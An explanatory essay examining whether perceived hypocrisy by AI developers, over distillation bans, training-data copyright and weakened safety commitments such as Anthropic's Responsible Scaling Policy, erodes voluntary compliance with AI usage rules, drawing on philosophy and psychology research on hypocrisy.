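# How perceived hypocrisy by AI developers affects compliance with AI safety norms

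## Which AI safety rules depend on voluntary compliance

AI safety norms are rules and shared expectations for preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Legislatures write some of them, but many of the rules people encounter in everyday use come from developers, the companies and groups that train AI models. Developers publish usage policies that list what users may not do, attach conditions to the models they give away, and expect rival developers to respect certain limits. They can only partly enforce these rules, so much of the compliance is voluntary. Critics accuse developers of breaking their own standards, exempting themselves from rules, and presenting commercial interests as safety concerns, and people who believe these critics may feel less obliged to comply.

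OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, restrict distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Users may not use OpenAI's models to produce training data for a model meant to substitute for OpenAI's own, or to score, rank or correct such a model's answers during training. OpenAI justifies the rule on safety grounds, saying that the new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

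Suppose a programmer is building a small general-purpose assistant and wants one of OpenAI's models to grade its answers. She reads the clause and notices that the rule doesn't quite match the reason given for it. The danger OpenAI describes would arise with any capable model that lacked safeguards, but the ban covers only substitutes for OpenAI's products, including those with excellent safeguards. OpenAI can also grant exceptions by contract. She concludes that the clause protects the company's sales at least as much as it protects the public. She then has to decide whether to obey it, with nobody monitoring her.

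The programmer's suspicion could be unfair, because a model good enough to replace OpenAI's is probably good enough to do damage, so a ban on substitutes may cover most of the models that could do damage. OpenAI set out its safety case in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on the day the clause took effect. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes an experiment from it in which OpenAI trained copies of one base model on either a stronger model's full reasoning or only the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored far higher on cybersecurity tests. That is a decent argument for keeping the full reasoning secret, but a weaker one for forbidding the grading the programmer has in mind. A rule can enrich its maker and still protect people, and whether she complies will depend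 on what she believes about it.

### Users, downstream developers and rivals

Almost everyone who uses a commercial model is subject to a usage policy. Such policies were common by 2024, when *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared those of 30 developers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models applies to individuals, businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' customers. Anthropic announced the latest update on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

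Developers have real power over these users because the models run on the developers' own machines. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and account closure among the possible penalties. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president (Henderson and Lemley, 2025, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

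A developer sees only the text that passes through its service, and the harm often depends on what the user does afterwards. Henderson and Lemley note that a fraudulent email can look identical to an innocent one. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, but a student who plans to hand in an essay and a curious reader can send the same request. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review legal or medical recommendations before a client relies on them, and that someone tell the client AI was involved. Both happen in a law office or a clinic, where Anthropic can't see them. It could monitor conversations more closely, but that would reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

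It is harder to enforce rules on downstream developers, who build on models that others have trained. Many of them use open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, so the maker can't stop misuse by closing an account and has to rely on a licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and about 12 per cent of those had one that restricted how the model could be used, for instance by forbidding harassment or malware. Existing software can often detect that a product contains a licensed component, but it is much worse at detecting what people use the product for. The paper describes tools for tracking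 adherence as "severely lacking".

Courts may not enforce responsible-use terms in model licences. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright law protects model weights, and without that protection a licence would grant few rights that users don't already have. An ordinary contract might still hold, but it would bind only the people who agreed to it. Some developers also choose the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, which grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for limits on use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued anyone over a responsible-use term, although people were plainly breaking such terms by making sexual images of others without consent. Meta did send takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model,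 but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

Most large AI companies now ban rival developers from distilling their models. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found such a ban in the consumer terms of every service they checked except DeepSeek, five out of six. Anthropic lists its ban under "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", near a rule against stolen payment cards, and gives no separate safety reason for it. Henderson and Lemley expect these bans to fare worse in court than any other term, because they explicitly restrain competition. If they are right, companies will have to rely on closing accounts. 新智元 reported that OpenAI closes thousands of accounts in coordinated networks each week, and sometimes tens of thousands. That figure is evidence of OpenAI's effort, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it without an estimate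 of the distillation that OpenAI missed.

AI developers also rely on their rivals' promises to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. A company usually records its promise in a safety framework, a published policy on how it will test and what it will do if it finds such abilities. Where no law requires the tests, a company that suspects a competitor of testing less thoroughly than it promised has no user account to suspend and often no contract to enforce. It can complain publicly or start testing less thoroughly itself.

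### Voluntary compliance and legitimacy

Voluntary compliance means following a rule for reasons other than fear of being caught or hope of reward. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a guide to research on public health law, contrast it with deterrence, in which an authority changes behaviour by raising the risks of disobedience. Deterrence works well where the authority can watch, as on aircraft, where smoke detectors and flight attendants keep passengers from smoking. It works badly where the behaviour is widespread or private, as governments discovered with masks and social distancing during COVID-19. Developers can monitor the use of a hosted chatbot to some extent, but the use of a downloaded model is more private, so rules about downloaded models probably depend more on voluntary compliance.

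Monitoring compliance more closely costs money and reduces privacy, and it can also make people less willing to comply voluntarily. Tyler and Mentovich cite studies in which threats weakened people's own commitment to a rule, an effect that economists call crowding out. An authority that relies on surveillance may then need more of it to make up for the lost goodwill.

Legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to make a rule and that they ought to follow it. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, and Tyler and Mentovich divide it into trust in the authority and a felt obligation to obey it. Surveys can measure both beliefs. Whether OpenAI has the right to forbid distillation is a separate legal and philosophical question.

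People also comply voluntarily for reasons unrelated to legitimacy. Hardly anyone wants help making a nerve agent, whatever they think of the company that forbids it. Tyler and Mentovich argue that legitimacy comes into dispute when an act doesn't seem wrong in itself and benefits the person who does it. Smoking in public was such an act until people learned that smoke harmed bystanders, which made bans easier to accept. Distillation and skipping a tedious professional review seem to be acts of this kind. If perceived hypocrisy reduces compliance, it probably does so mostly for rules against such acts, and much less for rules against weapons or child abuse.

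Some people do follow such rules even when no court enforces them. Henderson and Lemley observe that machine-learning researchers have called distillation that violates a developer's terms "stealing". One prominent researcher reportedly left Google because he believed it had trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs, which Google denied. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can initially have some moral respect for a rule even when it serves its maker's commercial interests, and that the maker could lose that respect.

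People break rules for different reasons. Evasion is breaking a rule quietly for gain or convenience without rejecting it. The programmer would be evading OpenAI's clause if she thought it was fair but broke it to save money. Defiance is breaking a rule because one rejects the rule or the authority behind it. She would be defying the clause if she broke it because she thought a company that had trained on other people's writing had no standing to forbid her from doing the same.

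### The argument and what would test it

The worry about hypocrisy can be set out as an argument:

1. People perceive hypocrisy or self-interest in the rules that developers make.
2. This perception lowers the legitimacy of the rules.
3. Lower legitimacy lowers voluntary compliance.
4. Part of the lost compliance is defiance.

Therefore, developers' perceived hypocrisy erodes compliance with AI safety norms.

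Hypocrisy here means professing a standard, or holding others to it, while failing to follow it or take it seriously oneself. A self-interested rule is one that benefits its maker, whether or not it also protects others.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about defiance, but the premise matters when choosing a remedy. Better detection should discourage someone who is evading a rule, whereas it may only confirm a defiant person's low opinion of the company.

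The argument also links perceived hypocrisy to compliance through legitimacy, and if both links are modest, the overall effect is small. Suppose, for illustration, that perceived hypocrisy and legitimacy have a correlation of −0.3, that legitimacy and compliance have a correlation of 0.3, and that hypocrisy affects compliance in no other way. The correlation between hypocrisy and compliance would then be about −0.09, and differences in perceived hypocrisy would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in compliance. An effect this small could still matter if a few violations did great harm, but it would be hard to detect and easy to exaggerate.

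Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in developers who defend training on the public's data and then forbid others to do likewise. Surveys of ordinary users and working programmers would be needed to show that this perception is widespread. The premise would be doubtful if most of them accepted the safety reasons or had never thought about the matter. The second is possible because few people seem to read the rules. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms of 86 AI tools and remark that very few users read such documents. They cite an earlier study in which 0.2 per cent of internet users clicked through to the terms. Somebody who breaks a rule without knowing of it is neither evading nor defying it, but may still have heard that the company is hypocritical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't fully refute the premise.

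Whether hypocrisy makes a rule seem less legitimate is best tested by experiment. A researcher can show everyone the same rule, tell a random half that the rule-maker breaks it, and ask how obliged people feel to follow it. Surveys alone are less useful because people have other reasons to resent these rules. For example, most of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied allow the provider, but not the user, to change them at any time, and a person could object to that without suspecting hypocrisy. The premise that hypocrisy reduces legitimacy would be wrong if people thought less of the company but still thought the rule was good.

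The best evidence of whether legitimacy affects compliance is how people behave when they believe nobody is watching, and their stated intentions are a poor substitute. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether people broke a rule because they thought little of whoever made it, or criticised the rule-maker afterwards to excuse themselves. Tyler and Mentovich report that values such as legitimacy influence rule-following more strongly than people's estimates of the risk of punishment do. Their evidence comes from police, courts and public law, so the finding may not apply to AI developers, which are private companies that users never elected but can usually leave for a competitor.

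Defiance will be the hardest part to establish, because from outside it often looks the same as evasion. Good signs of defiance would be people breaking a rule openly or to their own disadvantage, or violations rising after news of a developer's double standards while the gains and risks stayed the same. Violations that simply rose and fell with the price of the lawful alternative and the chance of being caught would point to evasion. Violators' own explanations need some discounting, because acting on principle sounds better than saving money. McDuff and colleagues fear a different kind of cynicism, in which people see that nobody can check whether users follow a licence and stop taking it seriously. That could produce the same rise in violations even if every developer kept its own rules.

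## What hypocrisy is, and what it does to a rule

People use the word "hypocrisy" for several kinds of behaviour, some of which discredit a rule far more than others. Shea calls these behaviours a "ragbag" in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*. Philosophers have proposed that the hypocrite's fault is deceit, not taking morality seriously, failing to act on her own judgements, or disregarding other people's equal standing. Shea thinks each proposal faces serious objections.

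Five kinds of hypocrisy matter for AI safety norms, and they are easier to tell apart in an example outside AI. Suppose a landlord bans smoking in his building.

- Breaking one's own rule: the ban covers everybody, and the landlord smokes in the stairwell at night.
- A double standard: the ban covers only the tenants, and he has no good reason for leaving himself out.
- A self-serving rule: the ban saves him money on redecorating, and it also protects the tenants' lungs.
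- Retreat from a promise: he promised new tenants a smoke-free building, then dropped the ban because the landlord across the road was attracting smokers.
- A hidden motive: he says the ban is for everyone's health, but he wants to drive out an elderly smoker who pays a low rent.

The landlord is a hypocrite, in the sense defined earlier, when he smokes in the stairwell or applies a double standard. He is also a hypocrite when he hides his motive, because he professes a concern for health that he doesn't have. Saving money on paint doesn't make him a hypocrite. Dropping the ban doesn't either, unless he never meant to keep it.

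His tenants may call him a hypocrite in all five cases. Vaughan-Johnston (2023) notes that ordinary people often use the word very differently from how philosophers define it, and that this usage still matters because people harshly judge those they call hypocrites. A company can therefore lose trust through conduct that few philosophers would call hypocritical.

### Four hard cases

A doctor who tells her patients to give up smoking but smokes twenty cigarettes a day breaks her own rule. Whether she has a double standard depends on how she regards her habit. Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, describe a woman who keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful every time. They don't count her as a hypocrite, because she blames herself as she would blame anyone else. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, is stricter about habits.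 He considers a vegetarian who gives in to ribs once merely weak, but one who regularly eats barbecue insincere.

Smoking is an awkward case for Aikin's test because a habit is what we should expect if the warning about addiction is true. Aikin accepts this, arguing that a father's inability to stop smoking strengthens the father's case against starting. The doctor's regret therefore seems a better guide than the number of cigarettes. A company has no cravings, though pressure from investors may affect its managers in a similar way. Weakness becomes a poor excuse for a company that repeats the same lapse for years and changes nothing.

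Criticism from a reformed offender is easier to defend. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, imagines Paul, who abandoned his family as a young man to tour the world and now criticises a 25-year-old for doing the same. Todd thinks Paul may do so as soon as he is truly committed to the value he once ignored, though his credibility takes longer to return. Outsiders can't inspect a company's commitments, so they have to wait for a better record. They may also ask whether the company still profits from what it did wrong. A developer that regrets how it gathered its training data but goes on selling the model will struggle to convince many people that it has reformed.

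Suppose a manufacturer of child car seats campaigns for a law requiring them. It would profit from the law, sincerely believes in it and would obey it. Bloomfield, in *The Character of the Hypocrite*, understands acting hypocritically as using a double standard to gain a wrongful advantage. The manufacturer gains an advantage but has no double standard, so it isn't a hypocrite. However, a cynical manufacturer would campaign for the same law, so people can learn more about a manufacturer's motives from what it does when safety costs it money, such as whether it promptly recalls a faulty seat.

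The last case is a firm that promises to test its products thoroughly, then drops the pledge because its rivals made none. If it promised to test only as long as its rivals did, it has kept its word. If the promise was unconditional, the firm has broken it, but may have been sincere at the time. Isserow and Klein (2017) point out that a mismatch between words and actions isn't enough to make someone a hypocrite, because people change their minds and give in to weakness. Aikin compares such situations to a train robbery, in which a passenger who says that everyone should rush the robber isn't a hypocrite for staying in his seat when nobody else gets up. A firm that made an unconditional pledge is more like a passenger who announces that he will charge alone. He may be wise to sit down again, but the others can fairly complain if they relied on him.

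How the firm explains itself probably matters too. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that people saw a change of position as less hypocritical when they knew what had prompted it. They saw more hypocrisy when someone confidently expressed a belief and then violated it. The researchers attribute these judgments to surprise. If the same holds for companies, a firm that made its pledge confidently and dropped it without giving a reason would look most hypocritical.

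### Whether hypocrites lose the right to blame

Someone who answers criticism with "who are you to blame me?" is challenging the critic's standing, or right to blame her. She can do this without denying or justifying what she did. In Fritz and Miller's example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the law school entrance exam, and Jeff then reproaches Kate for it. Kate deserves blame, but it seems wrong for Jeff to blame her.

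Fritz and Miller try to explain why. In simplified wording, their argument runs:

1. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking a norm, and has no good reason for the difference.
2. Someone with that disposition rejects the impartiality of morality, at least where that norm is concerned.
3. Rejecting the impartiality of morality means rejecting the equality of persons.
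4. The equality of persons is what gives anyone the right to blame others.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.

Therefore, the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm.

The appeal to equality builds on R. Jay Wallace, who argued in 2010 that everyone has an interest in protection from moral criticism. When Jeff blames Kate, he treats her as having given up that protection by cheating, and he owes it to her to give up his own protection for the same offence. By refusing, he treats his interests as more important than hers. Fritz and Miller think this explains the unfairness of spoken blame better than that of silent blame, which may never affect its target. They therefore locate the unfairness in Jeff's disposition, whether or not he voices his blame.

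The fifth premise looks the most doubtful. Fritz and Miller support it with the case of a son who disowns his family and later comes back to demand his inheritance. They make an exception for inalienable rights, and they need one, because a man who denies that people are equal still has a right to a fair trial. The argument works only if the right to blame is more like an inheritance than like a fair trial, and the son's case doesn't show that it is.

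The philosopher Macalester Bell objects that nobody thinks people lose their standing to blame others when they do it in petty, mean or arrogant ways. Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant person may hold himself to the same standard as everyone else, which the hypocrite refuses to do. Bell adds that people can learn from a hypocrite's criticism. Fritz and Miller accept that such blame can be useful, but deny that its usefulness gives the hypocrite the right to blame.

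Their reasoning also has the odd consequence that people can lose the right to blame others by making an exception for someone other than themselves. Suppose Olivia blames everyone for lying, including herself, except Paige, with whom she is infatuated. She too has rejected impartiality, so she loses the right to blame anyone for lying. Fritz and Miller accept this result, though some readers will take it as a reason to doubt the argument.

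Todd offers a different explanation, based on three shopkeepers who are furious about a shoplifter. Simon shoplifts from other shops. Sebastian has repeatedly set out to do so, but each time his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel would like to but has no transport. Fritz and Miller count people as hypocrites only if they have broken the norm, so Samuel escapes the charge through luck. Todd thinks all three lack standing to blame the shoplifter because none of them is committed to the value that condemns theft.

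A little evidence links hypocritical blame to weak commitment. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with wider gaps between their moral judgements and their actions were less willing to make an effort to benefit someone else. This is only a correlation, and effort in a laboratory task is a rough measure of commitment. Philosophers still disagree about which explanation is right, and *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the appeal to equality against three recent challenges.

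A more radical objection is that standing doesn't exist. On this view, Jeff does nothing wrong by blaming Kate, and his only fault is not blaming himself. Todd answers with the example of a colleague who is always late with emails and never sorry about it. The colleague's lateness is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains about somebody else's late reply, so Todd concludes that the complaint must add something objectionable. The sceptic can reply that this annoyance doesn't prove the colleague has lost the right to complain.

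Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. It assumes that Kate deserves blame, and an honest classmate could still blame her. The Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, makes a similar point about politicians who refused to wear masks during the pandemic. If mask mandates did the most good overall, a utilitarian would still want those politicians to advocate them.

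Blaming people also differs from making rules for them. The landlord who smokes in the stairwell may have no standing to blame a tenant who does the same, but he still owns the building, and the lease may still entitle him to ban smoking. Likewise, a developer can close an account without blaming anyone. The programmer who thinks OpenAI is in no position to condemn distillation therefore needs a further argument to conclude that she may distil its models. People may skip that step, and if they do, hypocrisy could make a rule seem less legitimate to them without giving them a good reason to think so.

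### When hypocrisy is evidence about the risk

Hypocrisy can also give outsiders a reason to doubt the danger a rule is meant to prevent. The people who train AI models presumably know more about them than most users do. If they warn of a risk and then don't act on the warning, perhaps they think the risk is small.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *You Don't Believe You!*, distinguishes hypocrisy about morals from hypocrisy about facts. A meat-eater who says that everyone has a duty to be vegan shows a moral failing, but his conduct is weak evidence about whether the duty exists, because most people fall short of their principles. If he says instead that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier, he seems not to believe his own claim. Safety rules usually rest on factual claims, for example that a model could help somebody build a weapon, so a developer's conduct can be evidence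 about whether those claims are true.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a risk is serious. She believes that a well-informed company would skip an expensive precaution 20 per cent of the time if the risk were serious, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. She then learns that the company skipped it. The probability that the risk is serious becomes

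(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25.

Her estimate of the risk has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, a large change, but most people would still want to guard against a risk of that size.

Now suppose that competition is fierce and any company that takes the precaution loses its customers. Companies would skip it 80 per cent of the time if the risk were serious and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't. The same calculation gives 0.40 / 0.85, or about a 47 per cent chance that the risk is serious. The outsider has learned almost nothing about the risk, because most companies would skip the precaution either way. Similarly, Aikin's train passengers stay in their seats although they know that the robber is dangerous.

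The inference is also weak when the harm would fall mostly on other people. A factory owner who lives upstream may selfishly pour chemicals into a river even though he knows they are poisonous, since they won't reach him. Caplan's meat-eater is harder to explain, because if he believes what he says, he is making himself worse off by giving up better food. An AI developer is somewhere in between. A catastrophe would hurt its staff too, but they would bear only a small part of the harm and might receive a large part of the profits.

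Circumstances can differ as well. A child may think it unfair that her father sends her to bed at half past seven and stays up himself, but, as Aikin points out, children need more sleep. A developer may have an equally good reason to let its own security researchers ask a model questions the public may not ask, if it has vetted the researchers and supervises their work.

Sometimes the lapse supports the warning, as with the smoking father. Another example would be a company that says competition is forcing everybody to neglect safety, and then neglects safety. If accused of hypocrisy, the company could reply that its own neglect is evidence for what it said. Aikin calls this kind of reply "tu quoque judo", after the Latin for "you too", because it turns the accuser's momentum against him. However, the neglect supports only the claim about competition, and doesn't show that the company had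 to compete.

Aikin also considers a different lesson, that the rule may be impossible to follow in practice. If a rich company believes in a precaution but regularly fails to take it, perhaps nobody can, and demanding it of smaller firms would be unreasonable. That would be a reason to change the rule even if the danger were real.

None of this matters much where outsiders can check the facts. Aikin notes that an argument can be sound whoever makes it, but that an insincere speaker may have chosen the evidence selectively. For example, OpenAI keeps its models' full reasoning secret, so other researchers can't easily repeat its distillation experiment on those models and have to decide how far to trust the result.

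Hypocrisy may therefore reduce compliance in a second way, besides undermining legitimacy. The programmer might fully accept OpenAI's right to make rules and still take less care to follow one, because the company's behaviour has persuaded her that the danger is slight. To change her mind, she would need to see better evidence of the danger, or see the company give something up because of it, rather than see fairer rule-making.

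### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. When someone condemns a bad act, listeners assume he doesn't do it himself, so a hypocrite gets credit for a virtue he lacks. The researchers tested this in five studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

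In the first study, 619 people read short stories about possible wrongdoing, such as an athlete taking drugs or a student cheating on an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how the character behaved. In the second study, condemning an act did more for a character's reputation than saying "I don't do that".

The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Its 451 participants read about people who did something mildly wrong, such as downloading music illegally or dodging jury duty. Some characters had just condemned the act, some had falsely denied doing it, and others had said nothing. On a sliding scale, participants rated the hypocrites about 32 on average, the liars 36 and the silent wrongdoers 45.

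When another researcher repeated the third study with 338 participants, the averages were 35, 36 and 47. The silent wrongdoers again did much better than the others, but the gap between hypocrites and liars was small enough to be due to chance. The repeat had too few participants to reliably detect a gap of the original size, so it is still unclear whether people think hypocrites are worse than liars.

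The fourth study is the most useful for anyone deciding whether to admit a failing. Jordan and colleagues found that participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, hypocrites confessed to a different offence of equal seriousness, and participants didn't forgive them. Confession seems to help when it corrects the false impression, but not when it only shows general humility.

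*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a limit to this. In six studies, a total of 3,545 participants judged people who said that lying is never acceptable and people who said that it sometimes is, after both had told equivalent lies. Participants judged the second group more harshly, although its words matched its behaviour and few participants thought lying was always wrong. In the first five studies, the difference in moral ratings was moderate, ranging from about a third to seven-tenths of a standard deviation. Participants took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, even after seeing the speaker lie.

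The two sets of results are compatible if people forgive someone who admits to breaking a standard ("lying is wrong, and I sometimes do it") more easily than someone who lowers it ("lying is sometimes fine"). A developer that admits to missing a safety test might then lose less trust than one that says some tests are optional. Honesty may be a special case, however, because someone who says lying is acceptable gives listeners a reason to doubt everything else he says. Huppert and colleagues also found that people, including US government officials, expect to be penalized for flexible statements, which may be one reason hypocrisy is so common.

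The penalty for hypocrisy varies with the audience. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, review the research and conclude that people often, but not always, judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two studies, with 962 participants in total, in which participants blamed people who had spoken in favour of climate protection more than others for environmentally damaging behaviour. The effect was smaller when participants strongly supported climate policy or were on the same political side as the hypocrite. If AI is similar, developers' hypocrisy will do the most damage among people who already doubt the risks, and those people probably had the least reason to follow the rules voluntarily.

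Companies may also get less sympathy than individuals. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that hypocrisy provoked more outrage when the hypocrite seemed competent, even at something unrelated. A skilled person's lapse may look calculated, and the leading AI developers seem highly competent technically. But nearly all of these experiments are about fictional individuals, and they measure blame, liking and trust, so they don't show whether people would disobey a rule because a hypocrite made it.

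People's motives affect whom they accuse of hypocrisy. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024) describes research in which people were more likely to see hypocrisy in their enemies than in their allies, partly because they disagreed about whether two actions were alike. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* (2023) proposes that people often make the charge to dismiss a message that threatens them, such as an attempt to control what they do. Usage policies are such attempts, so some users would probably call developers hypocrites whatever the developers did. But a user with a selfish reason for making the charge may still have noticed a real double standard.

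## What AI developers are accused of

Critics accuse AI developers of hypocrisy over distillation, abandoned safety promises, unguarded use of their own models, lobbying, and the terms they impose on users. Strictly speaking, some of these accusations describe self-interest or a broken promise rather than hypocrisy. Either can annoy people just as much, but calls for a different defence.

### Distillation and copying

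On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its restrictions on use in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek.

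OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies. OpenAI also described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that hid where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News. In written testimony to the committee, Mahmood said Google and xAI have accused Chinese companies of the same thing.

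In September, three US security agencies extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. At least one detail is wrong, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to be careful with the rest of the list.

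The American case against distillation combines several arguments, and people can accept one without the others. The safety argument, found in OpenAI's usage policy, is that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against bioweapons. Anthropic adds that the danger multiplies if whoever made the copy publishes its weights. According to ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios went further in an April memo, warning that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove protections.

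This is plausible, but distillation and weak safeguards don't always go together. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, partly on the harm their products currently do. Alibaba and Z.ai, which the US agencies accuse of distillation, got a C-minus in that category. DeepSeek got a D-minus. Mistral and xAI, which the agencies don't accuse, both failed. The grades also reflect privacy and past incidents, so they are only a rough guide to safeguards. Still, they suggest that a company's effort matters a lot, however it trained its models. Distillation matters mostly because it gives more companies powerful models sooner.

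The commercial argument against distillation is that distillers get cheaply what others paid a great deal to develop. The legal argument is that they broke terms they had accepted. Distillation itself isn't illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, though US officials have warned China that some of the conduct could amount to theft of intellectual property. Anthropic also makes a geopolitical argument. It supports limits on advanced chip exports to China because they help keep America ahead, and it says distillation undermines those limits. This argument may persuade American politicians, but programmers in China have no reason to find it convincing.

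Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met US officials in July, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation neutral and common and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

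Anthropic and the US agencies both call distillation a legitimate method and object to the false accounts and broken terms, so the defence that distillation is standard doesn't answer them. The ministry's comparison with American companies would be better if those companies had also broken the terms of the models they copied. DeepSeek may have broken its rivals' rules against distillation, but Pandit and colleagues found that it has no such rule itself, so it isn't hypocritical about distillation.

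Critics outside China made the stronger point that AI companies had trained their own models on copyrighted work without permission. Fortune (2026) reported this criticism alongside Anthropic's accusation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't, so the settlement was about how Anthropic had obtained the books.

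Anthropic downloaded books from pirate sites, and it now accuses its rivals of getting Claude's answers through fake accounts. In both cases a company took valuable material in a way it knew the owners hadn't approved, and used it to build a product. OpenAI, Google and Meta are open to the same criticism, since authors and publishers have also sued them over training data.

The cases differ in that Anthropic has paid for what it did, and copying a novel doesn't remove a protection against bioweapons. The charge of a double standard still seems fair against the companies' complaint about free-riding, because they were much more relaxed about free-riding when they did it themselves. The charge has little force against the safety argument, because the merits of that argument don't depend on who makes it.

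### Abandoned safety promises

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July 2026 that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The study it covered was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's index, which appeared at the same time and made the same finding. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to specified levels of danger.

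The best-known promise was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections each would require. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, the day after it accused the Chinese companies of distillation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update to the policy so far.

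The new version commits Anthropic only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does add some duties, in sections on regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and a roadmap for safety work. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited lessons from more than two years of using the policy and a wish to make its decisions more transparent. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

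Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic reserved the right to revise it and warned that it might relax important requirements if another developer went ahead without similar protections. In the train robbery described earlier, Anthropic would be a passenger who said he would rush the robber, but quietly added that he might reconsider if nobody joined him. Anyone who read the caveats has little to complain about. But the promise sounded firm, and people who chose to work for Anthropic or buy from it because of that promise can reasonably feel let down.

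Anthropic announced the new policy and explained it, so "quietly" is unfair. The company also keeps a public list of versions, with marked-up copies of the three revisions after version 3.0, though not of 3.0 itself. People judge a change of position less harshly when they know what prompted it, so this openness may have limited the damage. The blogger thezvi still wrote, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He also credited the company with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with an idea that California and New York later put into law.

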